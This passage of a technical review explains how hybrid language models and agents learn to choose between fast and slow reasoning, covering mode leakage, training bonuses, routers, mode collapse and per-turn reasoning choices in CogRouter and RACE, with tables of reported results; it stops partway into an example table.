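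Gan and colleagues set a separate length cap on fast responses for each question, because thinking at length about 1 + 1 may take fewer tokens than a direct solution to a contest problem. When the model answers a question in slow mode, it follows its reasoning with a solution that contains no exploration, and the length of that solution is a fair guide to how long a direct answer should be. The cap is twice the average length of these solutions, so if they average 400 tokens, a fast response may have up to 800. A correct fast response within the cap scores 2 points, a wrong one scores −1, and any fast response over the cap scores −2, even if it is right. A correct slow response scores 1.

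Fast responses from the resulting model averaged 837 tokens over five mathematics tests, compared with 5,876 for AutoThink's first stage and at least 2,281 for a rival method with one cap for all questions. On each test, fewer than 10% of these responses contained words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which suggest that a model is reconsidering. However, the model had come to use fast mode sparingly. Only 1.7% of its responses on AIME 2024 were fast, so the average for that test is based on very few cases.

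Released models also show mode leakage, which is long reasoning when the user has selected fast mode. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B averaged 11,394 tokens on AIME 2024 with thinking switched on and 4,062 with it off. Switching it off cut the text by almost two-thirds, but 4,062 tokens is still about 20 times the length at which DualMindVLM's procedure starts to label a question slow.

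*Path-Lock Expert* measures leakage, or reasoning that appears with thinking off, by average response length and by the number of self-correcting words per answer, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". In one example, Qwen3-8B with thinking off still used such words on a geometry problem and answered 51 instead of 113. With thinking on, it answered correctly. To check the word count, a second model, gpt-oss-20B, was used to look for leakage in responses from three sizes of Qwen3. It found leakage in 92% to 100% of the cases the word count had flagged, and none in an older model without a thinking mode.

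Neither response length nor the count of self-correcting words is a very stable measure. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B averages 12,506 tokens and 0.17 self-correcting words per answer on AIME 2024 in one of *Path-Lock Expert*'s tables, but 4,636 tokens and 2.54 self-correcting words in another.

*Path-Lock Expert* addresses the problem by giving each mode some weights of its own. Every layer of a language model has an attention part, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A Path-Lock model has one copy of the feed-forward part for each of the two modes and shares everything else. The control word in the prompt selects one copy for the whole response, and each copy learns only from examples of its own mode. The model needs about 1.67 times the storage of an ordinary one, but it does no more computation per token because only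 one copy runs.

The table compares fast mode in models trained on the same examples, with shared or separate weights. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens | Self-correcting words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | Shared | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| | Separate | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | Shared | 46.0% | 2,514 | 5.34 |
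| | Separate | 45.9% | 736 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | Shared | 3.3% | 1,037 | 0.00 |
| | Separate | 26.0% | 1,329 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | Shared | 30.0% | 2,910 | 3.22 |
| | Separate | 30.0% | 3,857 | 0.00 |

For Qwen3-4B, separate weights removed most of the self-correction and at least half of the text, and accuracy rose or held steady. Slow-mode accuracy on AIME also held up, at 61.3% against 60.0% with shared weights. Qwen2.5-7B's fast responses on GPQA, however, grew to 3,857 tokens with no self-correcting words and no gain in accuracy. The original model had scored the same 30% in 775 tokens. A check for self-correcting words would pass the longer responses, even though they would fail a check on length.

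Even in the best Qwen3-4B result, the fast mode writes 4,101 tokens per contest problem, so it is fast only by comparison. A response that long is not a direct answer in the ordinary sense, and an agent that relied on this mode for a quick reply would wait a long time.

### Why a response gets long

DualMindVLM's labels treat a long response as a sign that the question needs slow thinking. This is reasonable for questions like those the model trained on. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) reports that the length of a model's reasoning partly tracks difficulty on problems close to its training data, but not on problems with a different structure. Some of those problems needed very little computation, yet the model wrote very long responses and often failed to finish. This suggests that length partly measures how familiar a question looks.

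Long reasoning can also mean that a model is stuck. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's MATH-500 responses by length into ten equal groups. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% right in the third and fourth groups but 44.4% in the group with the longest responses. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 24.4%. Harder questions probably produce both the longer responses and the errors, so these figures do not show that the extra length causes errors. Unusual length was not a sign of failure for Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 models, which write very long responses to almost everything, so a length cutoff that suits one model may not suit another.

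If a model that behaves like R1 has written far more than usual, continuing is unlikely to lead to a correct answer, so an agent's designer may do better to have it stop and try something else.

### A different kind of reasoning, or more of it?

Lin, Chi and colleagues describe DualMindVLM's slow mode as "a distinct reasoning behavior". Their evidence is that the model was 0.7 to 3.9 points more accurate on all six tests when forced to use slow mode than when forced to use fast mode. But a model that wrote more of the same steps would probably improve as well, because it could use the text to work out intermediate results. Two other models trained to reason about images did worse than their base model when limited to 100 tokens and did better only after about 250, as expected if the benefit depended on room to write.

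In the forced runs, the lengths of the two modes also overlap across tests. On MathVision, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the fast mode averaged 271 tokens, more than the slow mode averaged on any of the other five tests. The prefix makes responses longer or shorter, but the question still determines much of their length. To show that the slow mode reasons differently, an experiment would have to hold length equal and find that the slow mode still did better.

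Two studies from 2026 come closer to such a test by examining the internal states of hybrid models. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran Qwen3 models on the same responses twice, once with thinking on and once with it off, and compared the activations. The activations differed, and length could not have caused the difference because the text was identical both times.

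Zhu and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO, keeping thinking off and scoring only correctness. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its responses grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and self-correcting words rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. Its activations moved 56% of the way from the fast state toward the slow one. In each group of sampled responses, the correct ones resembled the model's own thinking slightly more than the wrong ones did, which seems to be why scoring only correctness moved the model toward the slow state.

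To find out whether the shift caused the gain, Zhu and colleagues took the small part of the trained model's activations that best separates the two modes and reset it to the original model's values. That removed 75% of the improvement in accuracy and shortened the responses from about 7,000 tokens to 4,200. Resetting a random part of the same size removed none of the improvement, though resetting the part that varied most in ordinary fast responses removed 22%. When they instead tripled the change that training had made to the weights, half of the responses contained the marker that closes a reasoning section, although no such section was open. The marker came near the end of the response, where it would come in slow mode.

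Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, reached a similar result with three hybrid models and three training methods. When they pushed an untrained model's activations toward the slow state, without changing its weights, it gained 92% to 110% as much accuracy as the best training had produced. When they pushed the trained models back, nine versions that had improved lost 42% to 79% of their gains. Accuracy mostly rose smoothly as the push grew stronger. Both studies tested models of 8 billion parameters or fewer on contest mathematics, so results may differ for larger models or other tasks.

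These results suggest that slow mode in hybrid models is more than extra text, since the internal state differs even when the text is the same. But a model can be anywhere between the two states, which fits Evans and Stanovich's idea of modes on a scale better than their idea of separate types.

Zhu and colleagues also traced how the switch works. With thinking off, Qwen3's prompt ends with an empty reasoning section, and a small number of attention heads, the units that look back at earlier tokens, attend to that section throughout the response. Preventing the 5% of heads that attended to it most from seeing it moved Qwen3-8B 78% of the way to the slow state, compared with 3% for a random 5% of heads. Fast mode in these models therefore works partly by suppressing slow mode, and training can weaken that suppression. This may be one reason some leakage remains in Path-Lock models, which separate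 the feed-forward weights but share attention.

DualMindVLM is built on Qwen2.5-VL, which came without a switch for long thinking. The Qwen3 models had already learned a long thinking mode when Zhu and colleagues examined them. DualMindVLM's two prefixes may lead to different internal states, or only to shorter and longer versions of the same kind of response. Its accuracy and token counts are consistent with both explanations.

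## How does a system learn to choose between the modes?

A system with a fast mode and a slow mode has to choose one for each question. It doesn't know in advance how much the extra reasoning would help, so developers train it to estimate the benefit.

### When thinking pays

For a question *q*, the best mode *m* is the one with the highest value of

P(correct | *q*, *m*) − *c* × E(tokens | *q*, *m*)

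where P is the chance that the mode gives a correct answer, E is the average number of tokens it writes, and *c* is the price of a token, measured in accuracy. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) states the problem more generally, with any score for the usefulness of an answer. The rule is the same for effort levels or token budgets, which only add more modes to compare.

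Suppose, for example, that a user would give up five percentage points of accuracy to save 1,000 tokens, so *c* is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens.

| Question | Fast mode | Slow mode | Value of fast | Value of slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% correct, 100 tokens | 97% correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.945 | 0.870 |
| Hard | 30%, 200 tokens | 80%, 6,000 tokens | 0.290 | 0.500 |
| Nearly hopeless | 2%, 300 tokens | 10%, 12,000 tokens | 0.005 | −0.500 |

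Thinking is worthwhile only for the hard question, where it adds 50 points of accuracy and the penalty for the 5,800 extra tokens is 29 points. If the penalty per token doubled, the total would be 58 points, and the fast mode would be better there too. On the nearly hopeless question, thinking makes a correct answer five times as likely, but the gain is still smaller than the token penalty. Difficulty is therefore an imperfect guide, because the choice depends on how much the reasoning helps.

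According to *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025), the right choice depends on the complexity of the question, the ability of the model, and how much accuracy the user will give up for speed. The same training can also have opposite effects on models of different sizes. In *Think Only When You Need*, a 7-billion-parameter model thought less often on MATH-500 as training went on, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model thought more often.

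Thinking often adds little accuracy. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each MATH-500 problem 16 times in each mode. On the three easiest of the five difficulty levels, the fast mode was about as accurate as the slow one. Up to the fourth level, thinking raised the success rate on fewer than half of the problems.

That experiment used 32 answers per problem, so its method wouldn't save tokens in everyday use. A working system has to estimate the benefit of thinking with less computation.

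### Three ways of deciding

The model itself can choose one of the modes described in its instructions as it writes its response. DualMindVLM, for example, marks its choice by beginning with "Short Thinking:" or "Long Thinking:".

Alternatively, a router decides before the model starts to answer. The router may be another language model, the same model with a different prompt, a set of rules, or a small classifier, such as the linear one in Self-Route. The distinction between a router and a model that decides for itself is not always clear. *HRBench* counts AdaptThink as a router, although in AdaptThink the answering model makes the choice with its own first token.

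Escalation postpones the decision. The model starts in fast mode while a program monitors the text, and when a trigger fires, the model continues in slow mode with its partial answer in view. *HRBench* includes two triggers. One is a list of words such as "wait" and "hmm". The other is uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy:

H = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

The sum runs over the possible next tokens, and *p* is the probability of each. If the model gives one token 97% and three others 1% each, H is about 0.24 bits. If it gives four tokens 25% each, H is 2 bits. With a threshold of 1 bit, the system would stay in fast mode in the first case and switch to slow mode in the second.

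A router chooses a mode from the question alone, and a separate router's choices may not match what the answering model can do. Fang, Ma and Wang compared their self-deciding model, Thinkless, with a setup in which a separate 7-billion-parameter model routed questions to either a small reasoning model or a small ordinary one. On AIME 2024, the reasoning model solved only 28% of the problems, yet the router sent it fewer than half of them. The routed system scored 16.7%, while Thinkless chose slow mode every time and scored 27.3%. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, the routed system did slightly better than Thinkless, 85.9% against 84.2%. Thinkless had also been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the AIME gap is not all due to better choices.

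Escalation can use more information, since part of an answer already exists when the system decides. It also wastes little computation when the fast attempt is short. However, it can miss confident mistakes. If a model were as sure of a wrong answer as most people are of "ten cents" in the bat-and-ball problem, its entropy would be too low to trigger escalation.

### Learning from examples and from pairs

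The simplest training data are good examples. In *HRBench*, a model answers each mathematics problem several times, and the developers keep the correct answer with the fewest tokens. They can train the model to imitate that answer or train a router using the mode that produced it as the label.

The same samples are also used to build preference pairs. In each pair, the shortest correct answer is preferred to a longer correct answer, a wrong answer or an answer in a less suitable mode. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

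Keeping the shortest correct answer trains the system to use the fast mode on problems that mode solved only by luck. If the fast mode solves a problem one time in eight, the chance of at least one success in eight tries is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66%, so the training set would usually assign the problem to the fast mode even though that mode usually gets it wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tried a more careful version as a baseline, comparing success rates in the two modes and keeping correct fast answers only where the fast mode did at least as well. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned from these examples lost 5.1 points of accuracy on average over three tests and used only 2.9% fewer tokens. It also chose modes badly, using fast mode on 21% of AIME problems but only 9% of the much easier GSM8K ones.

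A model that learns by imitation also picks up biases in how its examples were chosen. In *Think Fast and Slow*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained agents with four depths of reasoning, from an instant reaction to detailed planning. When GPT-4o picked the depth for each training step, it tended to choose the two middle levels, and the agents learned the same tendency.

Reinforcement learning avoids some of these problems, because the model tries both modes itself and its scores depend on the results.

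### AdaptThink's bonus for not thinking

AdaptThink starts with a model that always reasons at length. Its fast mode is a response whose very first token closes the reasoning section, which leaves the section empty. The goal is to use this mode as often as possible without becoming less accurate than the starting model. To turn the goal into a score, Zhang and colleagues attach a penalty to any loss of accuracy and rearrange the terms. The advantage of a response *y* to a question *x* is then

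*A*(*x*, *y*) = δ × [1 if *y* is fast, otherwise 0] + *R*(*x*, *y*) − *R*_ref(*x*)

*R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *R*_ref is the starting model's success rate on that question, estimated before training from 16 answers. The bonus δ is 0.05 by default.

If the starting model solves a question 75% of the time and the fast-mode bonus δ is 0.05, a correct fast answer gets +0.30 and a correct slow one gets +0.25. A wrong fast answer gets −0.70 and a wrong slow one gets −0.75. On average, training favors the fast mode when its success rate plus δ is higher than both the slow mode's success rate and the starting model's. The bonus therefore sets how much accuracy training trades for skipping the reasoning.

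The starting model almost never closes its reasoning section immediately, so ordinary sampling would produce almost no fast answers to learn from. AdaptThink therefore sets the first token of each response during training. Half of the responses start with the marker that closes the reasoning section, and half start with a word that usually opens a long chain of thought, such as "Alright". The model generates the rest freely. To correct for the forced openings, the training program weights each response by the probability that the model would produce it without them, divided by the probability with which the program sampled it.

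Without the forced openings, GRPO never left slow mode. Its responses to MATH-500 problems shrank to about 3,500 tokens and then grew again, while AdaptThink's fell below 2,000 tokens. The next table shows how the size of the bonus affected the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its last two columns are averages over the three tests, compared with the starting model in slow mode.

| δ | Fast share, GSM8K | Fast share, MATH-500 | Fast share, AIME 2024 | Accuracy | Length |
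|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.4% | 50.0% | 0.2% | +5.5 points | −32.8% |
| 0.01 | 55.6% | 67.0% | 19.8% | +2.8 | −36.1% |
| 0.05 | 86.9% | 76.8% | 40.4% | +2.4 | −53.0% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 90.4% | 83.5% | −0.5 | −64.5% |

The model used fast mode for at least half of the easier problems even with no bonus. Some of the accuracy gain must come from the extra mathematics training, since the starting model had none of it.

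The bonus for a fast answer is fixed, whereas the formula at the start penalizes each token. On GSM8K, the starting model's slow mode wrote about 700 more tokens than its fast mode, so a δ of 0.05 amounts to roughly 7 points of accuracy per 1,000 tokens. On AIME 2024 the difference was almost 9,900 tokens, and the same δ amounts to 0.5 points per 1,000. AdaptThink therefore penalizes the longest reasoning too little. If neither mode ever solves a problem, fast answers get δ and slow ones get 0, so the model sensibly learns to answer in fast mode, which may partly explain the 83.5% in the last row.

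Rewarding a model for leaving its reasoning section empty doesn't always make its answers short. AutoThink's "fast" answers ran to nearly full length. AdaptThink mostly avoided this problem. The fast answers from its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 426 tokens, and 4.2% of them contained words such as "Wait", up from 0.9% before training.

In *TACLer*, Lai and Nissim (2026) question whether the model should choose, since people sometimes want a long explanation of an easy problem so they can check it or learn from it. They trained both modes together, moving from problems the model found easy to harder ones, and let the user choose the mode. On AIME 2024, their fast mode scored 39.6% with 6,056 tokens, better than any row of the AdaptThink table on that test. But it still used 2,532 tokens per MATH-500 problem, which is not very fast, and the staged training probably accounts for much of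 the gain.

### Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models

*Think Only When You Need* trains its models in two stages. The first uses 1.7 million examples to teach two response formats, long reasoning and direct answers. Questions in mathematics, programming and science come with long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and simple questions from real chatbot conversations come with direct answers. A tag at the start of each response marks the mode. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter model could produce both formats, but it used long reasoning on most MATH-500 problems, regardless of difficulty.

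The second stage teaches the choice, with a variant of GRPO:

1. The model answers each question four times, twice in each mode.
2. A program scores the answers. It uses fixed rules where there is a definite answer and a trained scoring model elsewhere.
3. The two modes compete on their average scores, and the fast mode gets a head start of 0.2. Both answers in the winning mode get 1 point and the others get 0.
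4. Within each mode, the better answer gets 1 point and the other gets 0.
5. The points for the better answer affect every token of a response. The points for the winning mode affect only the tag.

Suppose the slow answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and the fast ones 0.8 and 0.5. The averages are 0.75 and 0.65, but the 0.2 head start lifts the fast mode to 0.85, above the slow mode. After the usual GRPO scaling, the text of the better answer in each mode gets an advantage of +1 and the text of the worse one −1. Each mode tag gets its answer's advantage plus another +1 for fast or −1 for slow. The tag of the good slow answer therefore gets 0, while its reasoning gets +1. The model learns to reason well in slow mode but not to use that mode for this question.

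When the modes compete, training reinforces a mode that wins narrowly as strongly as one that wins easily. With two answers per mode, chance will decide many close contests.

*Think Only When You Need* introduces "hybrid accuracy" to measure how well a model chooses between modes. The model answers each MATH-500 problem several times in both modes, and a scoring model determines which mode did better, with near-ties going to the shorter one. Hybrid accuracy is the share of problems on which the model picks that mode when free to choose. The second training stage raised it from 34.2% to 71.9% for the larger model and from 41.4% to 54.4% for the smaller one. For the larger model, training on the same questions with DPO reached only 37.1%, and training on selected examples reached 49.7%.

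Random choices would score about 50% on this measure, so the smaller model's choices were barely better than chance. The larger model nearly always used the slow mode at first, so its starting score of 34.2% suggests that the slow mode was better on only about a third of problems. If so, always using the fast mode would have scored around 66%, and 71.9% is a modest improvement on that.

### Thinking as a tool

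*Switch-Reasoner* (Fang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes slow mode a tool the model can call, just as agents already call a search engine or a calculator. Given a question about an image, the model either answers or calls a "thinking" tool. The tool only returns an instruction to reason before answering, and the model continues from there. Because the choice is a separate, visible action, training can score it.

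Two corrections shape that score, on top of the points for accuracy and correct format.

One method uses a controller that tracks, across whole batches of questions, how often the model uses each mode and how accurate each mode is. If the fast mode is clearly more accurate but underused, the controller cuts the scores of slow responses in the next batch. It does the reverse when the slow mode is more accurate but the model mostly uses the fast one. It also intervenes when one mode has almost disappeared, regardless of accuracy.

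The other method works on single questions. The current model is made to answer each question several times in each mode. If thinking raises the success rate by enough, the question is labeled "must-think". If the fast mode is reliable and thinking does worse by some margin, the label is "safe-direct". All other questions are labeled "uncertain". The model earns extra points when its choice of mode matches the label and loses points when it doesn't, while uncertain questions don't change the score. Unlike in AdaptThink, the model is not pushed toward the fast mode when both modes do equally well.

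Fang, Fu and colleagues tested this on 11 kinds of image task with two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. "General" in the table means general image understanding, and the overall score also covers charts and locating objects.

| Model | Training | Mathematics | General | Overall | Share of slow responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Always slow | 71.9 | 64.8 | 70.7 | 100% |
| | Always fast | 43.4 | 64.1 | 65.0 | 0% |
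| | Batch correction only | 66.8 | 66.5 | 70.8 | 86% |
| | Both corrections | 67.2 | 68.3 | 71.6 | 52% |
| 8 billion | Always slow | 73.6 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 100% |
| | Always fast | 48.2 | 64.0 | 65.8 | 0% |
| | Batch correction only | 68.4 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 30% |
| | Both corrections | 68.8 | 68.8 | 72.2 | 38% |

Both versions matched or slightly beat constant thinking overall, while reasoning only about half the time or less. But each scored almost five points lower in mathematics, a loss offset in the overall score by gains on general questions. Either the models skipped reasoning on some mathematics problems that needed it, or their slow mode got less practice. With the question labels, the smaller model thought much less often and scored higher. The labels made little difference for the larger model, and producing them requires many extra answers during training.

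### Mode collapse

*Switch-Reasoner* uses a controller because models that learn to choose between modes tend to settle on one. *Learning When to Think* (2026) explains this mode collapse as a feedback loop. When one mode scores slightly higher, it becomes more likely and appears in more samples, which gives training more chances to reinforce it. An even mixture of modes is therefore unstable, while using only one mode is stable.

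A simplified calculation shows why the lost mode rarely comes back. If the model picks slow mode with probability *p*, each training step changes its preference for that mode in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in average score between the modes. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at *p* = 0.01, so learning is about 25 times slower for the same score difference, even if slow mode is now much better. At *p* = 0.01, about 92% of groups of eight responses contain no slow response, so GRPO can't compare the modes within them.

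The direction of the collapse depends on where the model starts and on what the score rewards. When Lin, Chi and colleagues trained DualMindVLM without length labels, relying on the instructions alone to get both modes, the model soon used only "Short Thinking:". The base model was already more likely to begin that way before any training. The slow mode also offered little gain in score, since even in the finished model it was at most a few points more accurate than the fast one. Without the labels, accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, was 72.6%, compared with 75.6% for the full method.

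Forcing half of the responses to begin with the labeled prefix fixed this, because both modes kept appearing in training. Forcing all of them gave the model no practice at choosing a prefix itself, and it scored only 73.4% on MathVista.

The agents in *Think Fast and Slow* collapsed in the opposite direction, using the deepest of four levels of reasoning in 76.8% of their steps after training. Yang and colleagues first gave the agents examples spread evenly over the four levels, so they had no strong initial bias toward any one. The researchers then trained them with ordinary GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation. An agent scored 1 if it completed the task in the required format and 0 otherwise.

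The score included no penalty for tokens, so the agents had no incentive to use fewer. GRPO also gave every step of a run the same credit. Runs with more planning succeeded more often, and each success reinforced all the planning in the run, including long deliberation about whether to walk through a door the agent had just opened.

Zhu and colleagues found that their models drifted toward slow mode when training scored only correctness. A single GRPO update also moved Qwen3-8B's activations toward the slow state, whether it reinforced correct answers or penalized wrong ones.

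Yang and colleagues fixed the collapse without penalizing token use. For every step of a successful run, their method rewrites the reasoning at all four depths, keeps the action fixed, and measures the action's probability under the model after each version. The depths that make the action most probable get most of the credit. The share of steps at the deepest level fell to 12.3%, and 55% of steps became instant reactions. Averaged over ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, success rose from 68.3% to 82.3%, with 62% fewer tokens.

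When Yang and colleagues applied the same weighting to failed runs, it penalized confident failures most. The agents learned to avoid confidence by hardly reasoning, and 83.1% of their steps became instant reactions. They also applied AdaptThink, which gives a bonus for skipping thought, to the same tasks. The bonus applied to the whole run, so it pushed every step toward the fast mode, including those that needed planning. Average success was 63.0%.

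Another cause is that standard GRPO divides each response's training signal by its length. If the first token sets the mode, its weight is about 1/500 in a 500-token response and 1/5,000 in a 5,000-token response. The push toward fast mode is then ten times as strong as the push toward slow mode, even when both answers are equally good. In Fang, Ma and Wang's experiment, the number of long responses per batch of 1,024 fell below ten within 120 training steps.

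One remedy gives the mode token a fixed weight of 1/1,000, whatever the length of the response. With this weight, the share of long responses rose at first, because the fast mode was still inaccurate, and fell as it improved. A weight of 0.5 sped up the learning too much, so the model assigned questions to slow mode before its fast mode had had time to learn them. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) reports a collapse in which the model stopped thinking about any question, however complex, and likewise gives the switching token its own training signal. *Learning When to Think* combines a forced warm-up with length caps for each mode and a penalty for imbalance.

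A model trained on both modes need not use them equally afterward. AdaptThink's 7-billion-parameter model saw both modes equally often in training, yet it answered 99.6% of GSM8K problems in fast mode and only 6.3% of AIME problems. A fast share that falls as questions get harder is a better sign that a model chooses well than an even split. In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026), the model answered up to 77.6% of MATH-500 problems without thinking and thought more often on AIME. Its fast answers were also more accurate than its slow ones, which the paper interprets as a sign of good choices. That is weak evidence, because any system that sends its easiest questions to the fast mode will show the same gap, even if the slow mode could have solved them all.

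## When in a long task should an agent stop to think?

Most of the systems so far choose a mode once for each question. An agent has to choose on every turn, and what it does on one turn affects the next. In one ScienceWorld task, for example, the agent must find a thermometer and measure the temperature of an unknown substance. At the start, it has to work out which rooms to search and in what order. If it finds no thermometer in the workshop, it has to revise the plan. But once it has opened the bathroom door, the obvious next action is to go in.

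### How agents differ from single questions

The thermometer task has a few hard steps among many easy ones, so neither mode suits the whole task.

A mistake at one step can also ruin the rest of the task. If an agent picks the right action 99% of the time and can't undo a wrong one, its chance of finishing a 30-step task is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. If less thinking lowers its accuracy to 97% per step, the chance falls to about 40%. A two-point drop in accuracy that would hardly matter on a single question lowers the chance of finishing this task by 34 points. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the loss is usually smaller.

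The gap in accuracy between high and low effort can still be large. In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. It handled 54.8% of cases correctly with high effort on every turn and 35.0% with low effort. On research questions that required searching a fixed collection of documents, its accuracy fell from 42.7% to 8.0%. The high-effort agent took about 55 steps per research question and the low-effort agent fewer than five, so the low-effort agent seems to have answered long before it had the evidence it needed.

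The third difference helps the agent. Unlike a model answering a single question, an agent can have its earlier reasoning in its input, so a plan from the first turn can still guide the fifth. This only works if the application sends the old reasoning back to the model, as Moonshot AI requires for Kimi K3.

### CogRouter's four levels

The agents with four depths of reasoning, which kept collapsing into constant deep thought under ordinary GRPO, belong to a system called CogRouter (February 2026). Yang and colleagues based its levels on ACT-R, a theory of human cognition in which practice turns deliberate work into automatic routine. On each turn, the agent first writes the number of a level and then reasons accordingly:

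1. **Instinctive response.** The agent writes a fixed sentence to the effect that it has finished thinking, and acts.
2. **Situational awareness.** It notes the current state and the available actions, and gives a reason for its choice.
3. **Experience integration.** It also states the goal and reflects on what its recent actions achieved.
4. **Strategic planning.** It also considers the likely effect of each possible action.

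In a sample run of the thermometer task, the trained agent planned at level 4 and did most of the walking and handling of objects at level 1. When it came to a locked door, it switched to level 3 and changed the plan. CogRouter learns when to make such a switch, whereas SwiftSage uses a hand-written rule.

The training has two stages. For the first, GPT-4o solved 500 tasks from ScienceWorld and 500 from ALFWorld, the household simulation. A program picked a level at random for each step, which kept the levels balanced, and GPT-4o wrote reasoning at that level for the action it had taken.

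The second stage is the reinforcement learning described earlier, in which the model rewrites its reasoning for each successful action at all four levels. For each level *k*, the training program computes the model's confidence in that action, *a*, which consists of *n* tokens:

*C*ₖ = (1/*n*) × Σ log P(*a*ᵢ | history, reasoning at level *k*, *a*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁)

This is the average log probability of the action's tokens. The program then turns the four confidence values into shares of the credit:

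*z*ₖ = (*C*ₖ − mean of the four) / standard deviation of the four

*g*ₖ = exp(2*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(2*z*ⱼ)

The four shares add up to 1. Each level's advantage is its share multiplied by the advantage that GRPO gave to the whole run. Here are two steps of the thermometer task with invented probabilities:

| Level | Average token probability, "go to bathroom" | Share of credit | Average token probability, first search action | Share of credit |
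|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 58% | 20% | under 1% |
| 2 | 93% | 30% | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 90% | 11% | 40% | 13% |
| 4 | 80% | under 1% | 60% | 85% |

At the start, the action makes sense mainly as part of a plan, so most of the credit goes to level 4. After the door opens, extra reasoning only makes the agent less certain of the obvious action, so level 1 gets most of the credit.

The formula does not include token counts, so CogRouter saves tokens only because level 1 often gives the most confident action. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences between levels. If the probabilities in the first case were 95.0%, 94.9%, 94.7% and 94.2%, the shares would be 60%, 31%, 9% and under 1%, almost the same as before. Training can therefore strongly favor one level even when the choice hardly matters.

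Yang and colleagues tested CogRouter on 200 tasks from each simulator, starting from Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives success rates and average tokens per task.

| Agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Average | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no training | 50.5% | 2.5% | 26.5% | 1,156 |
| First stage only | 57.0% | 35.5% | 46.3% | 3,778 |
| First stage, then GRPO | 83.5% | 53.0% | 68.3% | 4,367 |
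| CogRouter | 92.5% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 1,641 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 61.5% | 22.5% | 42.0% | 935 |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | 74.0% | 54.0% | 64.0% | 4,738 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025) | 70.0% | 44.0% | 57.0% | 6,920 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 73.0% | 40.0% | 56.5% | 11,367 |

The comparison with GRPO is the most informative because both agents had the same first stage and training tasks. A second model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, showed a similar gain over GRPO, 81.0% against 67.3%. But training takes longer, about 55 hours instead of 38 for Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld.

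CogRouter's lead over the large models means less, because those models were 9 to 18 months old when the study appeared and are well behind the best models of late 2026. They also had no practice in the two simulators, while CogRouter trained on thousands of tasks from them.

On ScienceWorld, the share of steps at level 4 fell from 21.9% at the start of a task to 6.8% later on, while the share at level 1 rose from 48.5% to 94.8% at the end. Yang and colleagues also report that the agent planned more on longer tasks, using level 4 for 7.6% of steps on short tasks and 22.4% on long ones. However, their four percentages for short tasks are identical to those they give for ScienceWorld as a whole. Both sets can't be right if the longer tasks differ, so the exact figures are doubtful.

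### How long earlier reasoning lasts

CogRouter judges the reasoning on each turn by the action that immediately follows. ARES judges effort levels in much the same way. It takes a short successful run and has the agent repeat each step three times each at low, medium and high effort. The label for a step is the lowest effort that reproduces the original action every time, and a small router learns to predict these labels. After further reinforcement learning, the router raised success in the simulated shop from 54.8% with constant high effort to 58.5%, and used 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens. But on a set of airline cases, it only matched constant medium effort, at 42.0%, and used more tokens.

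Neither method accounts for reasoning that may help several turns later. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this delayed effect in *When Should Agents Think?* In successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B on ScienceWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online store, they deleted all the reasoning after a chosen turn and had the model choose each later action again, four times. Some reasoning helped only with the next action, and some helped for several turns.

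Generating all those actions is slow, so Cheng and colleagues looked for a faster signal. They found that the model usually still chose the original action when the deletion barely lowered that action's probability, and often chose something else when the probability fell a lot. Computing the probability of an existing action takes much less time than generating new ones.

Their method, RACE (October 2026), uses this signal to decide which reasoning a run could do without:

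1. Keep the reasoning on the first turn.
2. Delete the reasoning on the second turn, and leave everything else as it was.
3. Recompute the average log probability of the action on that turn and of every later action.
4. If any of them has fallen by more than 0.001, put the reasoning back. Otherwise, leave it out.
5. Go on to the next turn, with the earlier deletions still in place.

A fall of 0.001 is tiny, equivalent to the average token probability dropping from 95.0% to about 94.9%. These falls can add up over many deletions, but 20 of them could lower it only to about 93%.

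Here is how the method would work on an invented run of the thermometer task.

| Turn | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|
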